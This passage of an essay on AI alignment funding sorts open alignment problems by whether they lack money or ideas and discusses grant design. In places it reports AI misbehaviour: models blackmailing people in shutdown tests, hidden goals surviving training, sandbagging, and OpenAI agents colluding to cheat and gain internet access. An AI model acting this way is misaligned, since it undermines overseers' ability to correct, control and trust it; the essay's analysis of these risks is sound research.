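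Many of the 60 projects apply an established field to alignment. Economists at Yale and MIT will study how rules and incentives could control AI systems, including ones designed to forget. Two physicists at Stanford will test a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what a model will learn. The project also paid for ARC's work on random networks, as *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) acknowledges. The funding has therefore already helped produce a result, though ARC had begun the research before 2026.

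Coefficient Giving has made a similar bet on mathematicians. In 2026 it gave an initial $10 million to the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, approving the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The institute's scientific director is Jacob Tsimerman, who in July won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco area for a semester. The first full semester begins in January 2027.

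Tsimerman told the Canadian magazine Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet" to make superintelligence safe, and added that mathematicians are comfortable working on problems with unknown answers. Visitors to the institute will first learn the existing theories, and the institute will publish notes and blog posts when academic journals would take too long.

The institute will be a good test of Yudkowsky's doubts about hiring proven geniuses from other fields. Mathematicians may do well on questions about debate or random networks, where colleagues can check their proofs, and less well at deciding what an AI system's goals should mean. A semester is also a fairly low-risk way to find out, because professors can try the subject without giving up their careers.

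### What would count as success by 2028

MIRI's team had years to follow an idea but published too little for outsiders to correct it. The latent knowledge prize collected many ideas for little money, but entrants had no support to develop them. Most of the progress came after the prize, when ARC's staff spent years on the problem and found a target they could measure. This is evidence that small teams can make progress in alignment theory, and it supports choosing problems with some external check.

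Resolution has much more money than MIRI or the latent knowledge prize had, and much better AI tools than MIRI had in 2017, so if it succeeds, funders won't be able to tell whether the money was responsible. By the end of 2028, they should at least be able to see whether the theories have begun to predict anything about trained models.

| Line of work | Would count as success | Would count as failure |
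|---|---|---|
| Debate | A theorem whose assumptions hold approximately in real training, and which predicts when debate will fail | Better theorems about debaters that no known training method can produce |
| Singular learning theory | Forecasts, published before training, of changes that ordinary tests would miss | Convincing explanations that researchers find only afterwards |
| ARC's estimates | An algorithm that beats sampling on trained networks with several layers and finds a rare fault that somebody planted | Further results that apply only to random networks |
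| Automated theory | Definitions and theorems, mostly by AI agents, that other groups choose to use | Thousands of correct proofs that nobody needs |
| Tsimerman's institute | Several visitors still working on alignment, with results that specialists build on | Interesting mathematics with no bearing on trained models |

A clear negative result would also be valuable, because a proof that a popular approach cannot work would save other researchers years. Resolution intends to publish obstacles as well as successes, and wants to stay independent of AI companies partly so that it can warn loudly if alignment looks too hard.

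Neither hiring 80 people nor raising another billion dollars would count as success. But the conditions on the last $52 million concern hiring and compute, so Resolution could receive the whole grant without achieving anything in the table.

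## Sorting alignment's open problems by what they lack

Money can finish only part of most alignment subproblems. Companies can buy a safeguard against questions about nerve agents, for example, but no budget would buy a classifier as hard to fool as a person. The sorting below therefore splits these subproblems instead of giving each a single label. It also adds three problems that have had less research of their own: specifying human values, keeping systems correctable, and safety among many interacting agents.

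### Values, correction and groups of agents

Specifying human values once looked like one of the hardest parts of alignment. According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand those values. AlphaGo Zero, a leading system of the time, had learned by playing millions of games of Go against itself, which taught it nothing about fairness. Developers then began training models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of people's values. They did this mainly to make models more capable, so much of the solution to this alignment problem came from another field, as superconducting tape did for fusion.

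Somebody must still decide whose values a system should follow when people disagree, and what those values imply in situations nobody has faced. In an interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving discussed a future in which machines produce and consume everything. Markets would then no longer guarantee people an income or political influence, so developers would have to include both in what they align AI to. Researchers can clarify such choices, but more funding can't settle them.

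A system is correctable if people can stop, retrain or replace it, even when this conflicts with its current goals. Jan Leike recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that most of the early models with heavy reinforcement learning would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic fixed this cheaply, at least for the tests that existed, by writing new training examples and practice scenarios. One researcher did most of the work. The rate of such behaviour fell to almost zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and was still almost zero months later.

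Evan Hubinger explains in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* why such tests may miss the worst case. Companies want AI that can pursue goals over long periods, for instance by running a business. A system with long-term goals of its own has a reason to behave well in training, since training would otherwise change those goals. Once it gives the answers its developers want, training has nothing left to correct, and the hidden goals can persist or drift. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route to misalignment a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and in late 2025 he still thought developers had barely encountered it.

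Groups of agents can go wrong in ways that tests of a single agent miss. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to cheat. A developer who runs it 100 times will probably see no cheating. But among 1,200 such agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one will start cheating, and if the agents can communicate, that agent may recruit others.

The agents that OpenAI lost control of in summer 2026 recruited one another. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write that the agents coordinated to cheat and get internet access, pressured one another and chose leaders. They have long warned of such behaviour and may be inclined to see it, but METR's investigation also found large-scale coordination. Better isolation would have prevented much of it. Predicting a group's behaviour from tests of individual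 agents is harder, and outsiders rarely get the records they would need to study it.

### The sorting

In the table, confidence means confidence that the second column names the main shortage.

| Problem | What is missing | Strongest evidence | Confidence | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities: showing what a model can do | Money, people, access | Governments and companies were using new benchmarks within about a year | High | Models that outgrow each test before anyone can use it |
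| Dangerous abilities: ruling out hidden ones | Ideas, access | Repeating a test cannot separate good behaviour from recognition of the test | Medium | A method that exposes sandbagging nobody planted |
| Securing weights: finished models | Money, willingness to slow down | Detailed designs based on proven technology | High | A theft from a site that followed such a design |
| Securing weights: training and research | Serial time, vetted staff, some ideas | New chips take years; nobody can reliably detect hostile training data | Medium | A reliable detector for such data |
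| Robustness: a few chosen subjects | Money | The best safeguards now take hours to break instead of minutes | High | A cheap attack that developers cannot patch |
| Robustness: all inputs | Ideas | Matching people on tiny pictures would cost about $1.3 trillion | High | A method that improves much faster with compute |
| Interpretability: dangers people can name | Money, people | Simple probes detected harmful requests almost perfectly | Medium | Models that learn to evade probes |
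| Interpretability: unexpected dangers | Ideas | More training improved reconstructions but did not make descriptions more truthful | Medium | A trusted measure of truthfulness that rises with compute |
| Scalable oversight: tasks with known answers | Money | For $18,000, AI agents recovered 97% of a performance gap; people had recovered 23% | Medium | Repeated failure to get such gains in large commercial models |
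| Scalable oversight: tasks without known answers | Ideas | Anthropic made little progress in 2025 despite a long effort | Medium | Success on questions whose answers emerge only later |
| Theory: proving stated theorems | Money | AI proofs of famous conjectures | Medium | Long, expensive searches that find nothing |
| Theory: choosing what to prove | Ideas, people, serial time | ARC's best result covers only untrained networks | Medium | Precise questions whose answers would show whether a real model is safe |
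| Human values: understanding them | Little | Models learn them from human writing | Medium | Later training that overrides what models learned |
| Human values: choosing among them | Political agreement, ideas | No experiment can settle whose values should count | Medium | A procedure that people with opposing values accept |
| Correctability: known tests | A little money | Blackmail in tests fell to almost zero | High | Resistance that returns in new situations |
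| Correctability: hidden goals | Ideas | Training cannot correct a goal that never affects behaviour | Low | A method that removes goals hidden by an independent team |
| Many agents: isolation and monitoring | Money, access | Ordinary engineering faults let OpenAI's agents communicate | Medium | Collusion despite sound isolation |
| Many agents: predicting group behaviour | Ideas, access | Very few detailed investigations | Low | Small trials that correctly predict how large groups behave |

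For most of these problems, money is no longer enough once people can't grade the results. General robustness is an exception, because money isn't enough even though anyone can check whether an altered photograph fooled a classifier. The table probably understates how many problems lack people, since published experiments show which methods failed but not which ones nobody had time to try.

The number of rows under each heading is a poor guide to how much of alignment can be solved with money. A reliable way to judge work that nobody can now grade would help with hidden abilities, oversight and the choice of theories. Theory could also quickly become a problem that money can solve. Halberstadt (2026), in *Why I support prosaic alignment*, asks whether researchers could break alignment into precise areas of mathematics for AI systems to solve. If they could, much of the remaining work would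 be paying for those systems to search for solutions.

### A scale of ten levels

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* expands Chris Olah's graph into a scale. Each level describes a possible world in which a particular technique would be enough to align AI capable of transforming society.

| Level | What would be enough | What that technique lacks now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, if nobody gives the system a bad goal | Nothing |
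| 2–3 | Feedback from people, then from AI that imitates them | Money |
| 4–5 | Scalable oversight, then with AI doing some of the research | Money where answers exist, ideas elsewhere |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses a model's internal computations | Money for known dangers, ideas for unexpected ones |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Money, access and very good security |
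| 8 | Theory that predicts how a system will behave | Mostly ideas |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of today's AI | Ideas |
| 10 | Nothing | – |

The scale agrees fairly well with the sorting, since the techniques for the harder levels mostly need new ideas. But it ranks techniques by the dangers they could handle, not by how hard they are to develop. It puts interpretability above scalable oversight, although companies already examine models' activations before release and debate, a form of scalable oversight, is still mostly experimental. The essay allows that the two rankings could differ.

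The scale also helps show which shortages matter. At level 3, researchers could leave general interpretability unsolved without a disaster, and misuse would be a relatively bigger concern. At level 8, solving every money-limited problem in the table would not be enough. When GPT-4 was a leading model, the essay put both the techniques in use and the difficulty of aligning such models at about 2 or 3, but said later models might need more.

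A follow-up, *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, describes what developers might see at different levels of difficulty. At the easy levels, faults are visible and patches usually work. At level 4 or 5, a model might answer honestly when someone could soon check, but tell officials what they wanted to hear about a policy whose effects would take years to appear. At level 7, it might deliberately make unrelated mistakes so that training would correct those and leave its hidden goal unchanged. At level 8 and above, methods that had worked on weaker systems would stop working.

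If a model still deceives people after careful training, alignment is probably harder than level 3, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence that alignment is easy.

### Methods that improve with compute

*The Sweet Lesson* takes its name from Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods that use more compute tend to overtake methods built on human expertise. It argues that solutions to AI safety should also improve with compute. For example, a longer debate should make a judge more confident in the honest answer. Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" would use extra computing time to better estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

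Stephen McAleer makes a stronger claim in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, which Brown (2025) presented on his behalf. If developers put ever more compute into reinforcement learning and add safety training only afterwards, the model may become good enough at deception to appear aligned. Monitoring by simpler models would be inadequate for the same reason. Safety methods would then have to scale with the training.

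A method that improves with compute can turn a problem limited by ideas into one limited by money, but only under two conditions. The first, from *The Sweet Lesson*, is that the result must be safe in the limit of unlimited resources. The second is that getting close enough to that limit must be affordable.

Suppose two methods for finding dangerous faults each miss half of them, and a developer can tolerate missing 1%. Each doubling of compute halves the gap between method A's miss rate and a floor of 20%, so method A can never reach 1%. Method B has no floor, but each doubling cuts its misses by only a tenth, so reaching 1% would take about 150 billion times as much compute. The developer needs a new idea in either case, even though both methods improve smoothly with compute.

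Sparse autoencoders resemble method A, because a lower loss doesn't guarantee a correct account of the model. Adversarial training for images is closer to method B in cost. According to a comment on *The Sweet Lesson*, training from human feedback also improves with compute, because larger reward models are harder to exploit. So improving with compute is not enough to show that a method will work on systems people can't judge. It also has little to do with several rows of the table, such as vetting staff or choosing whose values to follow.

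### Where the specialists disagree

Leike is among the most optimistic specialists, but agrees that many current methods will not work the same way once people can't understand what a model is doing. Leike disagrees with the pessimists mainly about whether people have to solve that problem themselves. Like Superalignment, Leike aims to build a trustworthy model that does alignment research as well as people do. If people could eventually align superintelligence, so could that model. Most of the work left before such a model exists is empirical, and money can speed it up.

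Others have become more hopeful. Leike wrote a worried internal memo in 2025 and later said it had not aged well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job that December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. The next month David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

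MIRI's researchers would class the decisive problems as needing new ideas. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current methods or understanding. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said in an August 2026 debate that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving indicated strong disagreement. Russell has gone further, saying that alignment might be impossible, as reported in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

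Paul Christiano, who has joined OpenAI's board, holds a position between these. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find the solution. He had already warned in a 2016 essay that people might build human-level AI without learning anything that made alignment easier. Morgan S (2026) revisited that essay in *Prosaic AI alignment*.

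*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes an important disagreement between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about how much we can learn about later models from today's. Hubinger gives a reason to doubt that today's models are a good guide. A weak model can play a villain from science fiction better than it can play a real superintelligence, so training favours the crude villain, whose bad behaviour is easy to spot. As models improve, training may start to favour characters that hide their intentions well.

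Recent evidence fits both views. The Information reported that in 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive. The tests detected the deception, as optimists would hope, but OpenAI's training had evidently not prevented it.

Specialists also disagree about how many chances developers will get, and this dispute will be resolved sooner than the others. Garriga-Alonso expects many chances, because new models are expensive and improve fairly slowly during training, so none should suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Christiano sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and thinks people might lose control during such a rapid advance. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%.

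People also disagree about how much alignment research AI can do before it becomes dangerous. Leike says researchers spend only a small part of their time deciding which ideas are worth trying. A reader replied, much as Carlsmith's critic did, that every task requires judgement, including deciding what to plot. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* also predicts no clear gap between the arrival of AIs that can do expert research and the wide use of powerful agents. If so, the automated researchers would have no time to finish the work before those agents are widely used.

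### Two ways to missort a problem

People can say a problem needs new ideas when it has never been properly funded. Some pessimists point out that machine learning has had a widely recognised breakthrough every few years since 2006, while alignment has had none. But suppose machine learning had one every five years, alignment had a hundredth as many researchers, and breakthroughs were proportional to the number of researchers. We would then expect an alignment breakthrough every 500 years, and 20 years without one would be almost no evidence that alignment was harder. But breakthroughs depend on more than the number of researchers, partly because each may need the one before, so the lack of one is still some evidence that alignment is harder.

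A serious attempt that failed is much better evidence that a problem needs a new idea. Superalignment does not count, because the team never got its compute. But in 2025, Leike's team at Anthropic focused much of its scalable oversight research on what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, made little progress and did not really know why. This was only one team's work over one year, so it suggests that an idea is missing but does not prove it.

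The opposite mistake is to call a problem money-limited because researchers are producing measurable work. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* explains that even a technique that cannot align powerful AI will make a system look aligned in the short term if it does what it was designed to do. Funders therefore see rising scores whether or not the approach will eventually work. The technique may also make the model more useful and easier to sell. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes the resulting worry that such work helps companies release models sooner without making superintelligence safer.

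Before counting output as progress, a funder can ask whether the score could still improve if the method were failing where it mattered most. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error could have kept falling even if its features were wrong, but the tests on artificial data could reveal that failure.

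## How funders can match the grant to what is missing

Funders who know what a problem lacks still have to decide how much to give, to how many people and for how long. Those decisions depend on how results grow with spending, which differs between problems limited by money and those limited by ideas.

### What the next dollar buys

When a known method exists, output usually grows more slowly than spending, because organisations hire the best available people and do the most useful tasks first. A simple formula for this is

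*Q* = *A*·*S*^β

where *Q* is output, *S* is spending, *A* is a constant and β is a number below one. If β is 0.7, doubling the budget raises output by 62%, and ten times the budget buys five times the output. Each extra dollar buys less than the last but still buys something, so a funder can keep giving until the money would do more good elsewhere.

Spending on an idea-limited problem may buy nothing until somebody finds the idea. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. It assumes that a certain total of spending solves the problem completely and that anything less achieves nothing. If that total is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time spending reaches *z* is

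log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

If the required total lies between $10 million and $100 billion, a range of four orders of magnitude, each doubling of cumulative spending adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling also costs twice as much as the one before.

| Spent so far | Chance of success by this point | Cost of the next doubling | Chance that it succeeds if nothing has yet |
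|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0% | $10 million | 7.5% |
| $100 million | 25% | $100 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 50% | $1 billion | 15% |
| $10 billion | 75% | $10 billion | 30% |

The figures in the last column rise because the model is based on the assumption that $100 billion would be enough, so each failure narrows the range of budgets that might work. But some problems have no solution. If a funder starts out believing there is a 50% chance that no budget would work, the figures rise only from 3.8% to 6%, while the price still goes up a thousandfold.

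Cotton-Barratt offers the model as a starting point for people who know very little, and funders often know more. For example, a new drug may depend on one clever molecule, but the trials will cost hundreds of millions regardless, so the first few million cannot be enough. Other problems may have a slow but fairly sure route to a solution. Existing methods might achieve human-level robustness on tiny images for about $1.3 trillion, and a new idea would matter because it could be cheaper.

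Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field should also gain roughly the same amount from each doubling of resources if its problems vary widely in difficulty and the hard ones are not systematically more valuable. The rule fails if one discovery matters far more than the rest. This may be true of alignment, because several of its problems lack the same thing, a way to grade the results.

### Ten approaches or one

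Because gains shrink as spending on one approach grows, funders usually do better by backing several. Ten independent approaches with a 3% chance each have a 26% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 3% chance of being true, and all would work if it were, the chance of at least one success is only 3%. The shared assumption might instead have a 10% chance of being true, with each approach then having an independent 30% chance of working. Each approach still has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is slightly less than 10%.

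Projects with different titles can depend on the same assumption. Ten teams could study sparse autoencoders in ten different models and all fail because the features were wrong. Before paying for the tenth project, a funder can ask every applicant what single finding would invalidate the work. If most of them name the same finding, funding them all does little to spread the risk.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

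Nate Soares of MIRI argues that alignment needs a lot of serial time. In his example, which uses invented numbers, the field must do 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be split into five-year pieces and done in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If powerful AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if the field got all 900 years of parallel work in exchange, because the 25-year pieces would not be finished in time.

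The same limit applies to any project. If a fifth of the work must be done one step at a time, adding staff can make the project at most five times as fast.

Soares thinks many people can share the work of observing how models behave, but that finding the right concepts may take several generations of researchers, each growing up with the partly correct ideas of the one before. New leading researchers also tend to start their own directions instead of speeding up existing ones, so if each direction takes 30 years, pursuing a hundred at once still takes 30 years.

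That last step holds only if the directions would all take about the same time. Suppose each would eventually succeed and is equally likely to take any time between 10 and 50 years. One direction takes 30 years on average, but the fastest of ten takes about 14. A funder who can't speed up any direction can still make it more likely that somebody has started on a fast one, by funding more of them.

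AI may shorten research that has to be done in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI systems may develop better research taste much faster than people can, which would help in a different way from running more copies. Nobody has yet shown this for conceptual alignment work, where agents have done worst. Until somebody does, serial research most needs an early start, because later donors can't make up the lost time with more money.

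### Long support in biology

Some of the best evidence on patient funding comes from the life sciences. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist in Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammals. Capecchi put almost all his effort into that project, and would probably have lost the grant if it had failed. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

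*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested whether gentler terms lead scientists to take more risks of this sort. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, funds people instead of projects, typically for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and anyone it drops gets two more years of funding while looking for another funder. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

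Azoulay and colleagues started with 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and a comparison group of 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH money. Dropping people with no good match left 69 appointed scientists and 348 prizewinners. The researchers gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled those of the appointed scientists, then compared how each group's output changed.

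The Howard Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 97% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. The two groups' output began to diverge only after four or five years.

The institute did not choose people at random, and its panel may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Its scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than the others. Azoulay and colleagues still credit the terms of the funding for most of the difference, but they doubt that anyone could easily expand the programme. It accepted only exceptional scientists, and its detailed reviews took a lot of eminent people's time.

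Alignment theory is small enough for a programme on this scale. The bigger difficulty is that support starting now might not show better results until 2031, and Kokotajlo expects AI to outdo human experts before then. Citations would also be a poor guide to quality, because experts in the field disagree about what good work looks like.

### What each kind of grant buys

| Kind of grant | What it buys | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
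|---|---|---|---|
| Large grant to an existing team | More of a method that works | Harder tests, security designs | New staff may outnumber the people able to supervise them |
| Compute | Experiments and automated searches | Problems with a trusted score or a proof checker | More wrong answers where nobody can check them |
| Prize | Attempts by people the funder has never heard of | Goals with a clear finishing line | Entrants must pay their own costs first |
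| Small exploratory grant | A few months to try an idea | The early stage of idea-limited problems | Takes almost as long to assess as a large grant |
| Long support for an individual | Serial time and freedom to fail | Theory and concepts | Results come late, and choosing people is hard |
| New institute | Mentors, shared tools and a way in for outsiders | Fields short of people | Draws experienced staff from other groups |
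| Payment in tranches | The option to stop | Projects that give early signs of failure | Staff may work towards the milestone instead of the goal |

Prizes have worked well when everyone could see who had won. The $10 million Ansari X Prize went to the first private team to fly a crewed craft into space twice within two weeks, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million trying. Alignment has few goals so easy to judge. ARC's prize for work on latent knowledge attracted many ideas, but ARC's staff had to look for a counterexample to each one. A prize for finding flaws planted in a model would be easier to judge, more like the X Prize.

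Small grants can pay for work that a larger organisation would never notice. In 2023 a regrantor at Manifund spent $7,200 to fund five weeks of Rob Long's research into AI consciousness, time Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4. A $2,500 grant was the first funding for Neuronpedia, whose interpretability tools Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use. The grant that started Timaeus also went well. But Manifund chose these examples because they succeeded, and a fair assessment would also count the failures.

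Paying a grant in tranches lets a funder try more ideas for the same money. Suppose each project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of success, and the first $2 million of work exposes 70% of the projects that would fail. A funder who stops those projects at that point spends about $5 million per project on average, so $100 million can start 20 projects instead of ten. The saving depends on a milestone that measures progress, which the hiring and compute conditions on part of Resolution's grant do not.

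### Faster grants and more founders

Coefficient Giving has moved towards large, fast grants. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. It says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Fewer checks make sense for a small grant that the funder can decline to renew, but the benefit is less clear for a very large one, because a new institute with 80 staff is hard to close.

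Coefficient Giving has also begun to look for people instead of waiting for applications. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that most activities that would help the world prepare for powerful AI have no significant project behind them, mainly for lack of promising applications. Peter Favaloro, who works on its technical grants, had earlier been somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready-to-fund proposals it was missing out on. This suggests that the field had little capacity to absorb more funding even when money was available, though a shortage of proposals may partly reflect a funder's reputation for being slow or hard to please.

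Project Tailwind, launched in September 2026, is the foundation's main response. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages.

| Stage | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000–$2 million | Developing an idea and a team over 9–18 months |
| Seed | $2–20 million | Launching an organisation over 18–36 months |
| Scale | $20 million to more than $200 million | Expanding a proven group, or starting a large one with exceptional founders |

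Founders can ask for the next stage after as little as three months if the work is going well. The programme also employs talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals. Paying in tranches like this is sensible, since a team can test an idea cheaply before hiring. But founders who know that quick signs of success bring more money may choose ideas that produce them, which serial research rarely does. Coefficient Giving admits that nonprofits have no measure of success comparable to rising revenue.

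### Too few grantmakers

All this depends on people who can judge proposals. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, put their number at perhaps 30 to 60 worldwide. In a recruitment post that spring, Coefficient Giving expected each new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. At $50 million a year, a grantmaker has about one working day for every $250,000, so a $25,000 grant that takes a day to assess takes ten times as much time per dollar as the grantmaker can average.

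One commenter doubted that the shortage was real. The commenter could name five established groups that could each use another $10 million, and noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund moves millions after hiring part-time evaluators for a month or two. Coefficient Giving said a good group might still lack money because it wanted other funders, because its next project fell below the foundation's standard, or because nobody had had time to look at it again. The foundation also spends much of its staff time working out what is missing and finding somebody to start it, which takes far longer than choosing among applications.

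Funders can support proven teams with fairly light checks in areas that mainly lack money. Finding someone to work on a problem that needs new ideas takes experts' time, so a shortage of grantmakers probably does the most damage there.

Regranting lets more people decide which projects to fund. In 2025 Manifund's 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that a well-connected newcomer's first $100,000 of grants will often be better spent than a full-time grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person can see only a small part of the field. This is plausible for small grants, and Manifund can test it cheaply by giving larger sums to people whose early choices turn out well.

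### Spending now or saving

Coefficient Giving thinks organisations gain more from money now than from the same sum in two years. Its co-founder Cari Tuna has regretted waiting before. In an interview with Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, she recalled identifying lead poisoning as a possible focus in 2019 and then acting slowly, partly to wait for more data.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, if other donors will have put $10 billion into a problem before the deadline, another $100 million adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success. The model does not account for timing, so this figure is the same whether the money comes early or late. Early money can do more if it pays for research whose steps must be done in sequence, or trains people who can supervise others when the rest of the money arrives.

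Waiting also has advantages. If AI agents keep improving, a dollar will buy more experiments next year than it does now, and some projects that now need a team for a year may need a week of compute. A funder could therefore delay large automated searches and fund sooner the work that depends on people learning from one another.

Savings may lose value, particularly if donors hold them in AI shares. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent got an estimate of 10% from Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several major safety funders are heavily exposed to such a crash. According to another comment, a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI slowed down. But a new organisation that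 has just hired 40 people would still need its funding. A funder can protect grantees by setting aside cash for the full term of each grant when it promises the money, which FTX's donors did not do.

### Objections to the current strategy

According to Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026. If its staff share a mistaken assumption, much of the field may share it too, and its grants may be less independent of one another than they look. Its share is falling as other funders grow, but new funders add variety only if they fund different work. Many currently give to one another or to the same well-known groups.

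Large grants can also draw talent away from small groups. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to raise salaries, and a five-person group that cannot match them may lose its best researcher. A commenter on its recruitment post also worried that the foundation would monopolise good people while keeping whatever flaws had led to its early grant to OpenAI. The foundation hopes to recruit many founders from AI companies, which would bring people into independent work instead of moving them around within it. It also advises would-be founders to talk to existing teams first and will consider paying for a new team inside one of them.

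Donors who own shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* quotes an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could eventually give $37–100 billion a year to all causes. Such donors may sincerely prefer technical research that makes models safer to sell over campaigns to stop building them. Regranting does not fully solve this, because many of Manifund's best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. The best argument for using them is that they know the research well, so a reasonable compromise is to let them judge technical projects and have someone else decide on grants for auditing or regulating their employers.

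The most serious objection is that research grants cannot buy what some problems lack, such as rules that bind every company or access for independent testers. Political money has grown quickly. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that political committees favouring AI safety had become a major funding force before the November elections, while a rival committee that started with more than $100 million received no new donations that quarter. Coefficient Giving has hired a new head of its Washington policy work. But campaign money cannot replace patient policy research, and Coefficient Giving's list of gaps includes advising governments in many important countries that have had little attention.

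### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a funder has $100 million for three problems in the sorting table, one that mainly lacks money and two that mainly lack ideas. The amounts below are illustrative.

| Problem | Total | Committed at the start | What would release the rest | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities: showing what a model can do | $40 million | $15 million to existing teams for harder tests and human baselines | A government or developer uses the tests within a year | Models outgrow two sets of tests in a row before anyone uses them |
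| Scalable oversight: tasks without known answers | $35 million | $5 million for 20 exploratory grants; $10 million to build a test whose answers emerge later | A method clearly beats simple rivals on that test; up to four methods get $5 million each | No method does so within two years |
| Theory: choosing what to prove | $25 million | The whole sum, mostly to support ten people for five years | – | After five years, unless other groups have begun to use the work |

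The first row gets the most money because existing teams can spend it well. A year should be long enough to judge the new tests, as it was for the 2024 benchmarks. If models outgrow the tests too quickly, more tests of the same kind will not help, and the funder should keep the remaining $25 million.

For scalable oversight, the funder pays for the test before committing large sums to any method. Judges might predict which of two unpublished experiments will work, and researchers would then run both. If each of the 20 exploratory grants has an independent 2% chance of producing a useful new method, together they have a 33% chance. To help keep those chances independent, the grants should rest on different assumptions, even if that means passing over a few stronger applications that resemble one another. If no new method beats the simple rivals, the remaining $20 million is better spent on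 another round of small grants than on a large programme for the least bad method.

The theorists need different terms. Ten people at $400,000 a year for five years would cost $20 million. The other $5 million would pay for outside criticism and for two years of reduced support for anyone the funder does not renew, as at Howard Hughes. In the second year, reviewers would ask whether the theorists were still trying difficult things and could say what would prove them wrong, not whether they had results. Without such terms, a sensible theorist would choose a problem sure to yield a paper by the first review.

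A funder who expects AI to outdo human experts within two years should shorten the grants in the third row, since most of their value would come too late. Half of that money could go to more exploratory grants in the second row, where agents can already run many of the experiments. A funder who expects to have ten years should do the reverse, starting by finding more than ten theorists.
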